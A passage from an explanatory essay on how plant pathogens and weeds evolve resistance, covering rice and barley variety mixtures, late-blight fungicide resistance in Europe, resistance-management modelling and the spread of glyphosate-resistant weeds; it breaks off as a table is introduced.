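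### How a mixture slows disease

Suppose a field contains equal parts of four varieties, each with a different R gene, and every strain of the pathogen can overcome just one of the genes. If spores land at random, three quarters of them land on plants they cannot infect. After five generations, the field has about a thousandth of the disease that a strain would cause in a field planted only with the variety it can infect.

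Real mixtures perform much worse, partly because many spores land back on the plant that produced them. If half do and the rest land at random, the reduction over five generations is only about tenfold.

Mixtures also slow disease in other ways. *Exploiting Biodiversity for Sustainable Pest Management* (2001), edited by Mew, Borromeo and Hardy, describes them in chapters by Chris Mundt, a plant pathologist at Oregon State University, and S. Koizumi, a Japanese rice researcher. Resistant plants block spores travelling between susceptible plants. A spore that fails to infect a plant can also trigger that plant's defences against other strains, although Koizumi thinks this matters less in rice because it protects only the leaves the spores touched.

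*Management of disease resistance diversity of cultivars of a species* (2004) lists spore loss and induced defences among the ways mixtures reduce disease. Mundt reports broad agreement that the most important effect is probably the greater distance between plants of the same kind, which reduces the number of spores that reach them.

In 1969 K. J. Leonard derived a formula for a mixture of susceptible and resistant plants:

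*r*ₘ = *r*ₛ + *k* ln *m*

Here *r*ₘ is the epidemic's growth rate in the mixture, *r*ₛ is its growth rate in a pure susceptible stand, *m* is the share of susceptible plants and *k* is a positive constant. Because the formula uses the logarithm of *m*, each halving of the susceptible share lowers the growth rate by the same amount. Results from experiments on several cereal diseases, including rice leaf blast, have fitted the formula.

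A mixture also changes which strains do well. In a pure stand, a strain that overcomes the variety's gene can infect every plant without competition from other strains. In an equal mixture, it can infect no more plants than a strain that overcomes one of the other genes. Finckh and Newton (2000), in *Cereal variety and species mixtures in practice, with emphasis on disease resistance*, add that defeated genes can still be useful in mixtures, since a gene that half the strains overcome still stops the other half.

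### Sticky rice in Yunnan

Farmers in Yunnan, in south-west China, grow sticky rice for festival dishes, and it sells for almost twice the price of hybrid rice. It is also very susceptible to blast. Before 1998, farmers sprayed it three to eight times a season, according to *Genetic diversity for sustainable rice blast management in China*.

Researchers from Yunnan Agricultural University and the International Rice Research Institute began looking for an alternative in 1997. Farmers disliked their first idea, which was to mix the seed. Planting different varieties in neighbouring small fields also failed, and the susceptible plots became badly diseased. Farmers in one village instead planted a row of glutinous rice between each group of four rows of resistant hybrid rice, as a few of them had done since about 1983. This worked so well that the researchers adopted it.

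Farmers planted such mixtures on all 812 hectares of rice in five townships in 1998, and on 3,342 hectares in ten townships in 1999. In their chapter in Mew and colleagues, Zhu Youyong and colleagues compared mixed plots with single-variety plots at 15 sites in the first year and 30 in the second, measuring the percentage of flower-head branches killed by blast. On glutinous rice, this percentage was 94–99% lower in the mixtures in 1998, with similar results in 1999. On the hybrids, it was 1–25% lower in 1998 and 59% lower on average in 1999, when farmers used no fungicide on the leaves or flower heads.

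The mixtures yielded 0.8 to 0.9 tonnes per hectare more than hybrid rice alone. Less disease explains only part of this gain, because farmers added the glutinous rows without removing any hybrid rows. Rice Today reported that mixtures in Sichuan yielded 0.5 to 1.0 tonnes per hectare more than hybrid rice alone even in 2001, when drought kept blast low. Glutinous plants in the mixtures also stayed upright in a rainstorm that flattened pure stands.

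The drop in blast in Yunnan is harder to dismiss, but it is unusually large. Mixtures in the Japanese trials that Koizumi summarises reduced leaf blast by 52% on average and blast on the flower heads by only 26%. Most of those trials used small plots during heavy epidemics, and spores blowing between the plots reduce the measured benefit of a mixture. Susceptible plants also made up only about a fifth of the rows in Yunnan.

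That arrangement protects the glutinous rice much better than it protects the hybrids' R genes. Those genes are in 80% of the rows, so by the planted-area calculation used for single genes, the odds of a virulent strain would multiply fivefold each generation. Two seasons were too few to test this. Zhu and colleagues expected the fungus to adapt eventually and screened 208 varieties to find new combinations.

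### East German barley

East Germany used mixtures on a much larger scale to control powdery mildew in barley. Mundt reports that mixtures grew from 0% to 92% of the barley area between 1980 and 1990, and that mildew severity fell from 50% to 10%. At their peak, the mixtures covered about 300,000 hectares. Farmers also needed less fungicide, even though the varieties in the mixtures did not differ greatly in resistance.

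There was no comparable region without mixtures, so some of the improvement may have had other causes, such as the first *mlo* barleys, which breeders released in these years. But the Yunnan results make it plausible that mixing contributed a good deal, particularly when nearly every field was mixed and few pure stands remained to supply spores.

The mixtures did not last long after Germany reunified in 1990. The usual explanation is that maltsters wanted single varieties, though it is hard to tell how much this mattered compared with other changes in farming. East German growers had certainly produced mixtures for malting, the subject of Schubert, Zimmermann and Skadow's *Growing malting barley variety mixes in the German Democratic Republic* (1989). Braugersten-Gemeinschaft's *1st German 2021 Spring Brewing Barley Crop Report* (2021) lists individual varieties such as Leandra for Saxony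 and Thuringia, both in the former East.

### Whether mixtures breed a strain that overcomes every variety

The main objection to mixtures is that they favor strains that can overcome several R genes. In a mixture of two varieties with one R gene each, a strain that overcomes both genes can infect twice as many plants as a strain that overcomes one. Strains can also adapt to one gene at a time, because a strain that overcomes only one can still multiply on the plants that carry it. Single-gene potatoes help strains adapt to a stack in the same way.

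The reward for the last step shrinks as the number of varieties grows. If spores land at random and each variety has one R gene of its own:

| Varieties in the mixture | Extra plants a strain can infect by overcoming the last gene | Loss of offspring that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 33% | 25% |
| 10 | 11% | 10% |

A mixture of ten varieties could therefore hold back the most virulent strain even if each virulence carried only a modest fitness penalty. Most models assume such a penalty, but Mundt doubts that it is consistently present in farm pathogens. Without it, the strain that overcomes every variety's resistance eventually dominates in all three mixtures.

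A race that overcomes every resistance gene in a mixture can appear soon after farmers start growing it. In 1995 farmers in Japan's Miyagi Prefecture began growing a multiline of the rice variety Sasanishiki, made up of three lines with different blast resistance genes. By 1996 researchers had found a race that overcame all three genes. Breeders added a fourth line in 1997, and in 1998 a race that overcame its gene turned up in one field.

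Blast still did little damage to the multiline. Koizumi attributes this to the rarity of the new races, weather that did not suit blast, and one fungicide spray a season, compared with the four or five that ordinary varieties commonly received. Because the weather and the spray both helped, the case is only weak evidence that a mixture stays useful after blast overcomes its resistance genes.

Koizumi's small-plot trials fit the table better. Races that overcame both genes dominated a two-line mixture in its second season. In a ten-line mixture, the most common race over three seasons overcame only three of the lines, and researchers never found one that overcame all ten.

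Mundt's review of the wider evidence reports that limited field observations had not found rapid selection for strains that can overcome many resistance genes, but that neither models nor experiments had settled whether it occurs. If such a strain appears, farmers can at least respond quickly by changing the mixture. The American Phytopathological Society (APS) notes that mixtures of existing varieties are quicker and cheaper to change than multilines, for which breeders have to produce each line separately.

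### Mixtures, rotations and mosaics compared with stacks

Farmers can also separate R genes by field or by year. In a mosaic, neighbouring fields have different varieties, and in a rotation, each field changes variety between seasons. Trials large enough to compare all these options with stacks are rarely feasible, so most comparisons come from models.

Rimbaud, Fabre and colleagues (2021), in *Models of Plant Resistance Deployment*, reviewed 69 modelling studies and found very few that allowed a direct ranking of deployment strategies. In those few, stacks of complete resistance genes controlled disease best and lasted longest if no strain could already overcome any of the genes. If such strains already existed, mosaics and rotations did better. Rimbaud and colleagues warn that breeders may struggle to tell which situation they face, because adapted strains can persist at very low frequencies.

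The mutation rate affects the ranking because it helps determine whether those strains exist. Their presence depends roughly on the mutation rate multiplied by the effective size of the pathogen population, which is smaller than the spore count if only a few spores survive the winter. If the product is far below one, adapted mutants may take a long time to appear, and a stack that takes several mutations to overcome can last. If it is well above one, mutants that can overcome each gene individually are probably already present, and the stack loses much of its advantage. Sexual reproduction can then combine the mutations, but only a few of the models included it.

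Fine mixing can also help control disease while making resistance fail sooner. It slows an epidemic by keeping plants of the same variety apart, but it puts resistant plants close to susceptible ones on which adapted mutants can arise. In several of the models Rimbaud and colleagues reviewed, resistance was therefore more likely to break down in well-mixed landscapes than in landscapes with large blocks of each variety.

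A resistance gene that fails early can still be worth planting. Rimbaud, Papaïx and colleagues (2023), in *Durable resistance or efficient disease control?*, simulated cereal rusts on crops with a major R gene and a gene for partial resistance in adult plants. Weak partial resistance lasted but gave little protection. Stronger partial resistance could fail quickly and still reduce disease in the short term, especially when the two genes were in different varieties in a mixture or rotation. This was because the rust strains competed with one another and lost fitness by adapting, so the result depends on that loss of fitness.

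### Why farmers and processors choose uniform crops

A farmer who grows one variety can sow, spray and harvest the whole field at the right time for that variety. Varieties in a mixture have to be similar in height, ripening time and quality, which rules out many combinations. Yunnan's farmers avoided part of this problem by harvesting by hand, so they could cut the glutinous rice separately when it ripened about two weeks after the hybrids. The extra labour was practical on farms averaging 0.23 hectares, but cutting the varieties separately would be much harder with a combine harvester.

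Buyers often want a predictable product too. Mundt says that mixtures can meet even the malt industry's standards, but a processor who buys a single variety does not have to check whether different varieties behave alike. Japan's multilines avoid most of this problem because their lines are nearly identical except for the R genes, but each Sasanishiki line required five to eight generations of backcrossing.

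Mixing can also mean planting less of the best variety. Suppose the best variety yields 10 tonnes per hectare in a healthy year and two others yield 9.5. An equal mixture of the three yields about 9.7. If an epidemic would cut the best variety's yield by 15% and the mixture's by 7.5%, the mixture yields more on average only if epidemics come in more than about four years out of ten. These figures are invented, but they show why a farmer who understands the risk might still plant one variety.

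Fungicides make that choice easier. *Why Do We Need Alternative Methods for Fungal Disease Management in Plants?* (McLaughlin, Roy and colleagues, 2023) describes growing methods such as mixing varieties as generally more laborious and less effective than fungicides. But in Koizumi's trials, a mixture with 75% resistant plants controlled blast about as well as fungicide did on the susceptible variety. Yunnan farmers who adopted mixtures spent $10.50 per hectare on pesticides, compared with about $43 for those who did not, and their net returns rose by $162 per hectare between 1996 and 1999.

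Mechanised farmers sometimes choose mixtures too. In autumn 1998, farmers sowed mixtures on 10% of the soft white winter wheat area in Oregon and almost 13% in Washington.

A farmer who plants a mixture bears all of its costs but gets only part of the benefit, because slower pathogen evolution helps everyone who grows varieties with the same R genes. Seed companies had a similar reason to keep using Texas cytoplasm before the 1970 maize epidemic. Official support can help overcome this disincentive. In Yunnan, local governments promoted the rice mixtures through village meetings, television and training, and in 2000 one prefecture held 286 courses for more than 25,000 farmers.

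## Fungicides that hit one target and fungicides that hit many

Farmers can keep planting uniform, susceptible varieties partly because they can spray them. Ritchie, Paveley and colleagues (2022), in *Testing fungicide resistance management strategies on the selection for Phytophthora infestans*, report that British potato crops can receive ten fungicide sprays a season on average. Single-site fungicides disable one molecular target in the pathogen, while multi-site fungicides disable many at once. Pathogens have often evolved resistance to single-site products within a few years, but rarely to multi-site ones. ("Resistance" here means a pathogen's ability to survive a fungicide, not a plant's ability to stop a pathogen.)

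### How one changed amino acid defeats a fungicide

A single-site fungicide usually binds to one protein and stops it working. Strobilurins, for example, bind to cytochrome b, which mitochondria need to supply energy. Many resistant strains have a mutation called G143A, in which a change to one letter of DNA replaces the protein's 143rd amino acid, glycine (G), with alanine (A). Alanine is slightly larger, so the fungicide no longer fits, but the protein still works.

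A pathogen can sometimes escape a resistance (R) gene by losing an effector, but it cannot lose cytochrome b, the fungicide's target. It needs a mutation that blocks the fungicide without disabling the protein. Few mutations do this, but pathogen populations are large enough to produce them anyway. If only one spore in a billion had a suitable mutation, a hectare of potatoes with 1% disease would still produce one or two such spores.

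Some pathogens cannot easily become resistant through a mutation that protects others. In many rust fungi, the G143A mutation would stop the cell from processing the cytochrome b gene correctly, so strobilurins have remained useful against them. *Comparative analyses of fungicide sensitivity and SSR marker variations* also rated the late blight pathogen's risk of developing resistance to the strobilurin azoxystrobin as low.

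Copper and mancozeb are multi-site fungicides, which react with chemical groups found in many different enzymes. A strain that altered one enzyme would still die because the others would fail. This resembles a stack of R genes, but the pathogen faces many more obstacles. It could still get around all of them at once by keeping the chemical out of its cells or breaking it down, and some bacteria that infect plants have evolved resistance to copper in this way.

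Multi-site fungicides have to stay on the leaf surface, because inside the plant they would damage the plant's enzymes as well as the fungus's. They therefore cannot cure an established infection or protect leaves that grow after spraying. Many single-site fungicides enter the leaf, which is one reason farmers came to rely on them.

### How long fungicides lasted

The table gives approximate dates for the main fungicide groups. CAAs (carboxylic acid amides) and OSBPIs (oxysterol binding protein inhibitors) are used against late blight and related diseases.

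| Fungicide or group | What it disrupts | In use from | First resistance in the disease named | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benzimidazoles, such as benomyl | cell division | late 1960s | about 1970, powdery mildew | 2 |
| Phenylamides, such as metalaxyl | RNA production | late 1970s | 1980, late blight | 2 |
| Strobilurins | energy supply | 1996 | 1998, wheat powdery mildew | 2 |
| Fluazinam | energy supply | 1992 in the Netherlands | 2009, late blight | 17 |
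| CAAs, such as mandipropamid | cell wall | about 1990 | 2021, late blight | 30 |
| OSBPIs, such as oxathiapiprolin | a protein that binds fatty molecules | mid-2010s | 2023, late blight | 8 |

These dates mark when resistance appeared, but a product could remain useful elsewhere for much longer. The choice of disease also matters, since grapevine downy mildew became resistant to CAAs long before late blight did.

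Fluazinam complicates the distinction between single-site and multi-site products. It disrupts energy production in a fairly non-specific way, and some researchers thought resistance extremely unlikely. Dutch growers used it heavily for 17 years before a less sensitive clone, EU33, appeared. EU33 competed poorly with other strains and soon disappeared from Dutch fields, but another clone, EU37, was also less sensitive and competed better.

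FRAG-UK (2024), the British advisory group on fungicide resistance, notes that after phenylamides failed in the 1980s, nobody reported resistance to another late blight fungicide group for nearly 30 years. In the following decade, there were reports of resistance in Europe to three more groups and again to phenylamides, in clone EU13.

Denmark's experience with EU13 suggests that this kind of resistance can recede. In *Drivers of Phytophthora infestans population change in Denmark*, Abuley and Hansen (2026) report that the clone appeared there in 2007 and increased along with metalaxyl use. After metalaxyl left the Danish market in 2014, EU13 fell to less than 0.1% of samples.

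### EU43 and resistance to two groups

Abuley and Hansen first found EU43 in 2018, in Danish fields that farmers had sprayed with mandipropamid. This CAA fungicide blocks an enzyme the pathogen needs to make cellulose for its cell walls. Resistant strains have the mutation G1105S, a change of one DNA letter that replaces a glycine with a serine.

Syngenta, which makes the CAA fungicide mandipropamid, tested about 2,000 late blight samples collected across 25 European countries between 2008 and 2020 and found no resistance to CAAs. *The Emergence and Management of CAA and OSBPI Fungicide Resistance* (Borghi, Moles and colleagues, 2026) dates the first outbreak of resistance to Denmark in 2021, though some EU43 isolates from that year were apparently still sensitive. In *Characterization of new resistance mechanisms for CAAs and OSBPIs in Phytophthora infestans*, Derpmann and Mehl (2026) compared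 isolates from 2021 to 2023 for the chemical company Bayer and described resistance to both CAAs and OSBPIs accumulating over time.

By 2023, some EU43 strains also resisted OSBPIs. These strains had one or both of the mutations G770V and N837F in the protein that OSBPIs target. N837F replaces one amino acid but requires two changed DNA letters, so it should be rarer than a single-letter change, yet it appeared within about eight years.

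*Population Structure of Phytophthora infestans in Israel Changes Frequently* gives EU43's share of European samples up to 2023, and Hansen and colleagues give the later figures:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 2% | 17% | 23% | 9% | 10% |
| Netherlands | – | 42% | 55% | – | 15% |
| Germany | – | 7% | 50% | – | 18% |
| Belgium | – | 12% | 35% | – | 10% |
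| France | – | – | – | 10% | 24% |

A specialist quoted in Farmers Weekly's *Why late blight management just got more complicated for 2024* said Dutch growers "broke every rule in the book" with CAAs and oxathiapiprolin during the severe epidemic of 2023. Danish growers mixed and alternated fungicides that disrupt different processes in the pathogen. Borghi (2024), in *Field and environmental diagnostics for monitoring resistance evolution in P. infestans*, credits this approach with reducing selection for EU43 by 40% in Denmark that year. Growers in other countries then changed their programmes too.

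Most of the fall came in 2024, so the dry weather that distorted the 2025 samples cannot explain it. The national figures also fell too far for a change in the mix of countries to be the whole explanation. France was the exception. David Cooke of the James Hutton Institute in Scotland told British Potato's *EU43* that French growers had reportedly followed the advice less closely, though he called this evidence anecdotal.

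Syngenta's isolates show that OSBPI resistance has not fallen in the same way:

| Resistant to | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 55% | 63% |
| CAAs only | 16% | 6% |
| OSBPIs only | 6% | 22% |
| Both groups | 23% | 10% |

Adding the rows shows that CAA resistance fell from 39% to about 16%, while OSBPI resistance rose from 29% to 32%. Most samples from 2024 and 2025 came from field trials, so the percentages do not represent European farms as a whole.

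Genetics may partly explain the difference. Borghi describes the CAA mutation as recessive, so a strain resists the fungicide only if all its copies of the gene have the mutation. The OSBPI mutations are dominant, so one copy is enough. If a tenth of gene copies have a mutation and strains mate at random, 1% of offspring resist the fungicide when the mutation is recessive and 19% when it is dominant.

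OSBPI resistance has also reached EU36, Europe's most common clone. Cooke and colleagues report that a Belgian laboratory found resistance to oxathiapiprolin in 40% of its EU36 samples from 2024. Of 14 Belgian samples sequenced, eight had the same mutation as EU43 and six had a different change at the same position.

### EU46 and EU37

EU46 grew from about 4% of European samples in 2024 to 7% in 2025 and spread to 14 countries, even though the dry weather did not favour blight. It resists OSBPIs, but researchers disagree about how well CAAs control it.

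Derpmann and Mehl found that an EU46 isolate could have the mutation for CAA resistance in about 60% of its gene copies and still be sensitive. After exposure to a CAA, some isolates had the mutation in more than 90% of their copies and became resistant. In a greenhouse trial, the full dose of a CAA only delayed disease from a previously unexposed isolate. The strain adapted after about five days, and by the end of the trial all its copies were mutated. A strain can adapt this way by losing its remaining normal copy, which requires neither mating nor a new mutation.

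Borghi and colleagues found that six consecutive CAA sprays increased the share of EU43 in field trials but not EU46. They suspect that OSBPIs are responsible for EU46's spread. Each company's result suits its commercial interests, since Syngenta sells mandipropamid and Bayer sells Infinito, a competing product that worked well in Bayer's own tests. Lynott, Lees and Cooke (2026), who are more independent, found in *Monitoring sensitivity to fungicide active ingredients in the UK population* that EU46 was resistant to oxathiapiprolin and possibly less sensitive to mandipropamid.

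EU37 declined as growers used less fluazinam. Fluazinam's share of the area treated with fungicide in England and Wales fell from 20% in 2016 to 4% in 2018 and 3% in 2020. EU37 fell from 25% of British samples in 2017 to just under 10% in 2021, and across Europe from 14% in 2018 to 1% in 2025. Hansen and colleagues attribute the decline to the change in fluazinam use, but EU36 was spreading at the same time and probably displaced some EU37 for other reasons.

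### When to mix, alternate or raise the dose

van den Bosch, Oliver and colleagues (2014), in *Governing Principles Can Guide Fungicide-Resistance Management Tactics*, propose a simple way to predict whether a change in spraying will speed up resistance. They define the selection coefficient as

*s* = *r*ᵣ − *r*ₛ

where *r*ᵣ is the growth rate of the resistant strain and *r*ₛ is that of the sensitive strain. If the pathogen is exposed to the fungicide for a time *T*, the ratio of resistant to sensitive strains multiplies by *e* to the power *sT*. Anything that reduces *sT* slows resistance.

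Suppose that both strains grow at a rate of 0.2 a day without fungicide, that a full dose cuts the sensitive strain's growth by 75%, and that half a dose cuts it by 50%. Each spray lasts a week, and farmers spray six times. The figures are invented, and the example assumes that the effects of two fungicides in a mixture multiply:

| Programme | *s* per day | Days of selection | Ratio multiplies by |
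|---|---|---|---|
| Six full doses of one fungicide | 0.15 | 42 | 545 |
| Six higher doses, which cut sensitive growth by 90% | 0.18 | 42 | 1,900 |
| Three full doses, alternating with another fungicide | 0.15 | 21 | 23 |
| Six full doses, each with a partner that halves all growth | 0.075 | 42 | 23 |
| Six half doses, each with a partner that halves all growth | 0.05 | 42 | 8 |
| Six half doses, each with a partner that cuts all growth by 20% | 0.08 | 42 | 29 |

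Raising a fungicide's dose makes resistance spread faster because it slows the sensitive strain without affecting the resistant one. Alternating it with another fungicide shortens the time during which resistance is an advantage. Mixing in a second fungicide slows both strains, which narrows the absolute difference between their growth rates.

Half-dose mixtures can be better or worse than full-dose alternation. Splitting a dose increases selection for resistance, because two half doses usually suppress the sensitive strain more in total than one full dose. The partner fungicide has to offset this increase, and in the example the mixture is better only if the partner cuts growth by more than 25%.

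Van den Bosch and colleagues compared predictions of this kind with published experiments:

| Change in spraying | Selection rose | No effect | Selection fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher dose | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| More sprays | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Same total dose split over more sprays | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixing partner added | 1 | 5 | 43 |
| Some sprays replaced with another mode of action | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| Half-dose mixture instead of full-dose alternation | 2 | 4 | 6 |

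Across experiments and models, 84% of results agreed with the predictions and 5% contradicted them. Publication bias may make the agreement look stronger than it is. In nearly all the mixture experiments, the pathogen was evolving resistance to only one of the two products.

Using high doses to prevent resistance does not work for most plant pathogens, though many people in farming still believe it does. Van den Bosch and colleagues think the idea may have come from work on insects. When resistance is rare in a sexually reproducing insect, nearly all resistant gene copies are in individuals that also have a sensitive copy, and a high dose can kill those individuals. Most plant pathogens either have only one copy of each gene when farmers spray or reproduce as clones. The late blight pathogen has at least two copies, but EU46's rapid adaptation is a reason to doubt that high doses would work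 there either.

Ritchie and colleagues tested the advice on potatoes, using EU37 and fluazinam. They ran six field trials in England and Scotland between 2019 and 2021, comparing nine programmes of six sprays. Failed DNA tests and a season without selection left only three trials with usable results. In those three, mixing and alternation both slowed the rise of EU37 compared with fluazinam alone. The two strategies did not differ significantly from each other, though three trials could easily miss a moderate difference.

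EU37 still increased in the programmes that included fluazinam. In an older experiment, Cohen and Samoucha likewise found that mixing metalaxyl with mancozeb delayed resistance, but resistant strains still took over completely during 50 days of repeated use of the mixture.

Slower selection alone therefore cannot explain why EU43 declined. If EU43 had no disadvantage, every CAA spray would raise its share and other sprays would leave it unchanged. It must have grown more slowly than its rivals when CAA fungicides were not in use, either because resistance itself weakens it or because EU36 is a stronger competitor. Mixing and alternation gave that disadvantage more time to take effect. Growers can't count on a similar decline in a strain that resists a fungicide and also competes well, such as the resistant variants of EU36.

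The partner in a mixture also has to control the resistant strain on its own. CPM (2025), a British farming magazine, reports Bayer glasshouse tests on EU43 isolates that resisted both CAAs and OSBPIs. The partner fungicide amisulbrom gave more than 70% control at the full dose but only 20–25% at 60% of that dose. A half-dose mixture that slows selection while resistance is rare could therefore leave a crop poorly protected once resistance is common.

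Early action matters because resistance is very hard to detect at first. In one model that van den Bosch and colleagues cite, a resistant strain took about five years to grow from one in a trillion to 1% of the population, and two more years to take over. They recommend managing resistance from the day a new fungicide goes on sale.

### The loss of multi-site products

Multi-site fungicides are good mixing partners because they slow every strain and are unlikely to select for resistance to themselves. But disrupting many processes can make a chemical harmful to people and wildlife. The European Union (EU) banned mancozeb over concerns about reproductive harm and hormone disruption. It had already refused to renew its approval of chlorothalonil, another multi-site fungicide, partly because its breakdown products could contaminate groundwater. Copper is still legal, but it builds up in soil,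 so the EU limits how much farmers can apply.

Borghi and colleagues date the mancozeb bans to 2021 in the EU and 2025 in the UK. CAA-resistant late blight appeared in Denmark in 2021, so the EU ban is very unlikely to have caused the original mutation. It may have helped resistant strains spread by removing a fungicide commonly mixed with CAAs, though changes in weather and in the use of other fungicides make this hard to test.

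Two single-site fungicides can protect each other in a mixture, but they also select for resistance to both. Ritchie and colleagues measured resistance only to fluazinam, so their trials could not show this disadvantage. They cite work on septoria leaf blotch of wheat in which adding chlorothalonil to two single-site fungicides reduced selection for resistance to both.

The late blight strain EU43 first appeared in Britain just as mancozeb was going out of use. In November 2025 an agronomist found heavily blighted potato plants in Suffolk that had grown from tubers left in the ground. Farmers Weekly's *Herbicide-resistant late blight strain detected in UK for first time* (2026) reports that DNA tests on the one confirmed sample found resistance to CAAs and OSBPIs. The strain may have come from France. One late-season sample doesn't show that EU43 has become established, and Lynott and colleagues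 have found no resistance in the clones that dominate British fields.

UPL, which sells potato fungicides, expects British growers to replace some of their mancozeb with fluazinam. That would again favour EU37, which makes up 3% of British samples, according to British Potato. In *Late blight resistance management strategies*, Ritchie, Joynt and colleagues (2026) count ten modes of action still available in the UK, but they do not yet know the smallest number that growers could manage with.

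Growing potatoes with more disease resistance would reduce the number of sprays needed, giving fungicides less time to select for fungicide-resistant strains. The James Hutton Institute's *Farmers warned that cultivar resistance must play an increasing role* recommends such varieties for this reason, alongside rotating fungicides. But Ritchie and colleagues note that British farmers usually choose which potatoes to grow based on market demand rather than disease resistance.

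## Glyphosate and the weeds that survived it

Weeds evolve resistance to herbicides much as fungi do to fungicides. Glyphosate, which the American company Monsanto began selling in 1974, disables a single enzyme, yet 22 years passed before anyone confirmed that a weed had evolved resistance. At least 62 weed species have now evolved resistance to glyphosate in the field, though four Monsanto researchers argued in 1997 that this was unlikely.

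### How glyphosate kills a plant

Plants need an enzyme called EPSPS, which animals don't have, to make three of the amino acids in their proteins. The enzyme joins two smaller molecules, and glyphosate resembles one of them closely enough to take its place. In *Thirty years of glyphosate-resistant crops and weeds*, Alcántara-de la Cruz, Guidi and colleagues (2026) explain that the plant then runs short of these amino acids and of related compounds such as lignin, and its cells die.

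Glyphosate acts slowly, travelling from the sprayed leaves to the growing points of the shoots and roots. It binds tightly to soil, so it doesn't affect weeds that come up after spraying. It also kills crops, so at first farmers used it mainly to clear land before planting and to control weeds between rows of trees or vines.

### Monsanto's forecast

Bradshaw, Padgette and colleagues noted in *Perspectives on Glyphosate Resistance* (1997) that few plants tolerate glyphosate naturally and that long and extensive use had produced no verified case of a weed evolving resistance. They thought the herbicide's unusual properties might explain this, including how plants process it and its lack of activity in soil.

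They also had laboratory evidence. Researchers had tried to select glyphosate-resistant plants and cells, sometimes after inducing mutations, with only limited success. Changes to EPSPS that protected it from glyphosate seemed likely to make a weed less able to survive. And to make a crop tolerate the herbicide, engineers had needed complex genetic changes that Bradshaw and colleagues thought unlikely to happen in nature.

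Alcántara-de la Cruz and colleagues report that scientists at the time estimated that only about one EPSPS gene copy in 20 million would give resistance, and that Monsanto assumed strong resistance would take at least two simultaneous changes to the EPSPS enzyme.

Bradshaw and colleagues say in their abstract that there were no verified cases of glyphosate resistance in the field, but they cite a 1996 Australian conference paper, *Glyphosate resistance in annual ryegrass*, that had already reported the first one.

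### Spraying over the growing crop

The first glyphosate-tolerant crop, an engineered soybean, reached American farmers in 1996. Many such crops carry a bacterial version of EPSPS that keeps working when glyphosate is present, so farmers could spray a whole field after the crop came up.

American farmers have planted tolerant varieties on more than 80% of their soybean area every year since 2003, according to *Confirmation of herbicide resistance mutations Trp574Leu, ΔG210, and EPSPS gene amplification*. By 2015 the figure was around 90% for soybean, cotton and maize. The worldwide area of tolerant crops grew from 1.7 million hectares in 1996 to 179 million in 2014. Monsanto's patent on glyphosate expired in 2000, which made the herbicide cheaper.

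Tolerant crops also solved an existing resistance problem, because farmers could spray them with glyphosate to kill weeds that had become resistant to ALS inhibitors. Farmers in the southern United States had relied on these herbicides, which block a different enzyme, to control a pigweed called Palmer amaranth. *Multiple-Herbicide Resistance Is Widespread in Roadside Palmer Amaranth Populations* reports that plants resistant to ALS inhibitors appeared in 1993 and were becoming widespread in part of the region a few years later.

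Farmers then stopped using most of the alternatives. The number of herbicides they applied to at least a tenth of American soybeans fell from 11 to one, glyphosate. They also ploughed less, which reduced soil erosion and saved fuel.

Before glyphosate replaced them, ploughing and other herbicides did much to keep it effective, because they killed weeds whether or not the weeds resisted it. As an invented example, suppose a resistant weed leaves 50 seedlings, ploughing kills 90% of them, and a second herbicide kills 90% of the rest. On average half a seedling survives, so the resistant line usually dies out. If the farmer relies on glyphosate alone, all 50 survive.

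Resistant plants were not rare enough to make up for this over such a large area. Top Crop Manager, a Canadian farming magazine, gives an estimate of one glyphosate-resistant plant in 100 million, and says fields often have more than a million weed seedlings per hectare. At those rates there would be about one resistant plant per 100 hectares, or 17,000 across the tolerant crops grown in 1996 and 1.8 million across those grown in 2014. This is only a rough guide, since the seedlings belong to many species and the odds of resistance differ between them.

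### The record since 1996

*Overview of glyphosate-resistant weeds worldwide* (2018) places the first case of resistance in an Australian apple orchard, where rigid ryegrass had become resistant by 1996. Glyphosate-tolerant crops did not cause that case. CropLife's *Restocking the Herbicides Toolbox* dates the first resistant horseweed in the United States to 1998, in Delaware. Resistant Palmer amaranth followed in 2004, in Macon County, Georgia. By 2008 the United States had nine resistant species. Mike Owen, a weed specialist at Iowa State University, told Grainews in *U. S. Has 9 Weeds With Glyphosate Resistance* (2009) that most of the resistant populations came from places where farmers continuously grew tolerant cotton or soybean.

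The figures below come from Ian Heap's database, the *International Survey of Herbicide-Resistant Weeds* (Heap, 2026), which counts the weed species with at least one resistant population. Synthetic auxins, such as dicamba and 2,4-D, are herbicides that imitate a plant growth hormone.

| Year | Species resistant to glyphosate | To ALS inhibitors | To synthetic auxins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1 | 54 | 14 |
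| 2000 | 3 | 81 | 21 |
| 2005 | 14 | 105 | 25 |
| 2010 | 25 | 133 | 27 |
| 2015 | 39 | 162 | 36 |
| 2020 | 56 | 172 | 42 |
| 2025 | 62 | 176 | 44 |

The number of glyphosate-resistant weed species was still 62 in June 2026, according to *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024*. Australia has 21 of these species and the United States has 18, even though Australia planted only 1.35 million hectares of tolerant crops in 2024. Heavy use of glyphosate in orchards or on land without a crop can evidently select for resistance too.

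Alcántara-de la Cruz and colleagues think the count has grown more slowly since 2020 because most species able to evolve resistance under decades of spraying have already done so. The count also doesn't measure the area affected. In Brazil, resistant sourgrass (*Digitaria insularis*) has only two entries in the database, but it spread from almost nothing in 2008 to 18.7 million hectares in 2025. The same review cites an estimate that resistant weeds now affect about 55% of Brazil's grain area and cost farmers $1.34 billion in 2025, not including lost yield.

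Resistance can spread from field to field instead of evolving separately in each one. In Argentina, one grower helped spread resistant johnsongrass across much of the country by moving contaminated machinery from north to south.

### How weeds survive, and where the forecast failed

The most common recorded mechanism of resistance is a mutation in the EPSPS gene, which Monsanto's researchers had thought unlikely to help a weed. A single change at the 106th amino acid of the enzyme this gene encodes usually makes a plant only two or three times as resistant. That is enough to survive some normal doses, and uneven spraying leaves many plants with less than the full dose. The survivors reproduce, and a second mutation can add to the first in a later generation, so the two don't have to occur together.

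Goosegrass in Malaysia evolved resistance to glyphosate in two steps. In 2002, researchers reported plants with one genetic change that were two to four times as resistant as normal plants. In 2015, they reported plants with two changes that were 31 times as resistant. Biotechnologists had used the same two changes to make glyphosate-tolerant maize, so the weed had evolved one of the modifications that Bradshaw and colleagues thought were unlikely to arise in nature.

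Measurements on smooth pigweed (*Amaranthus hybridus*) show what each step gains and costs:

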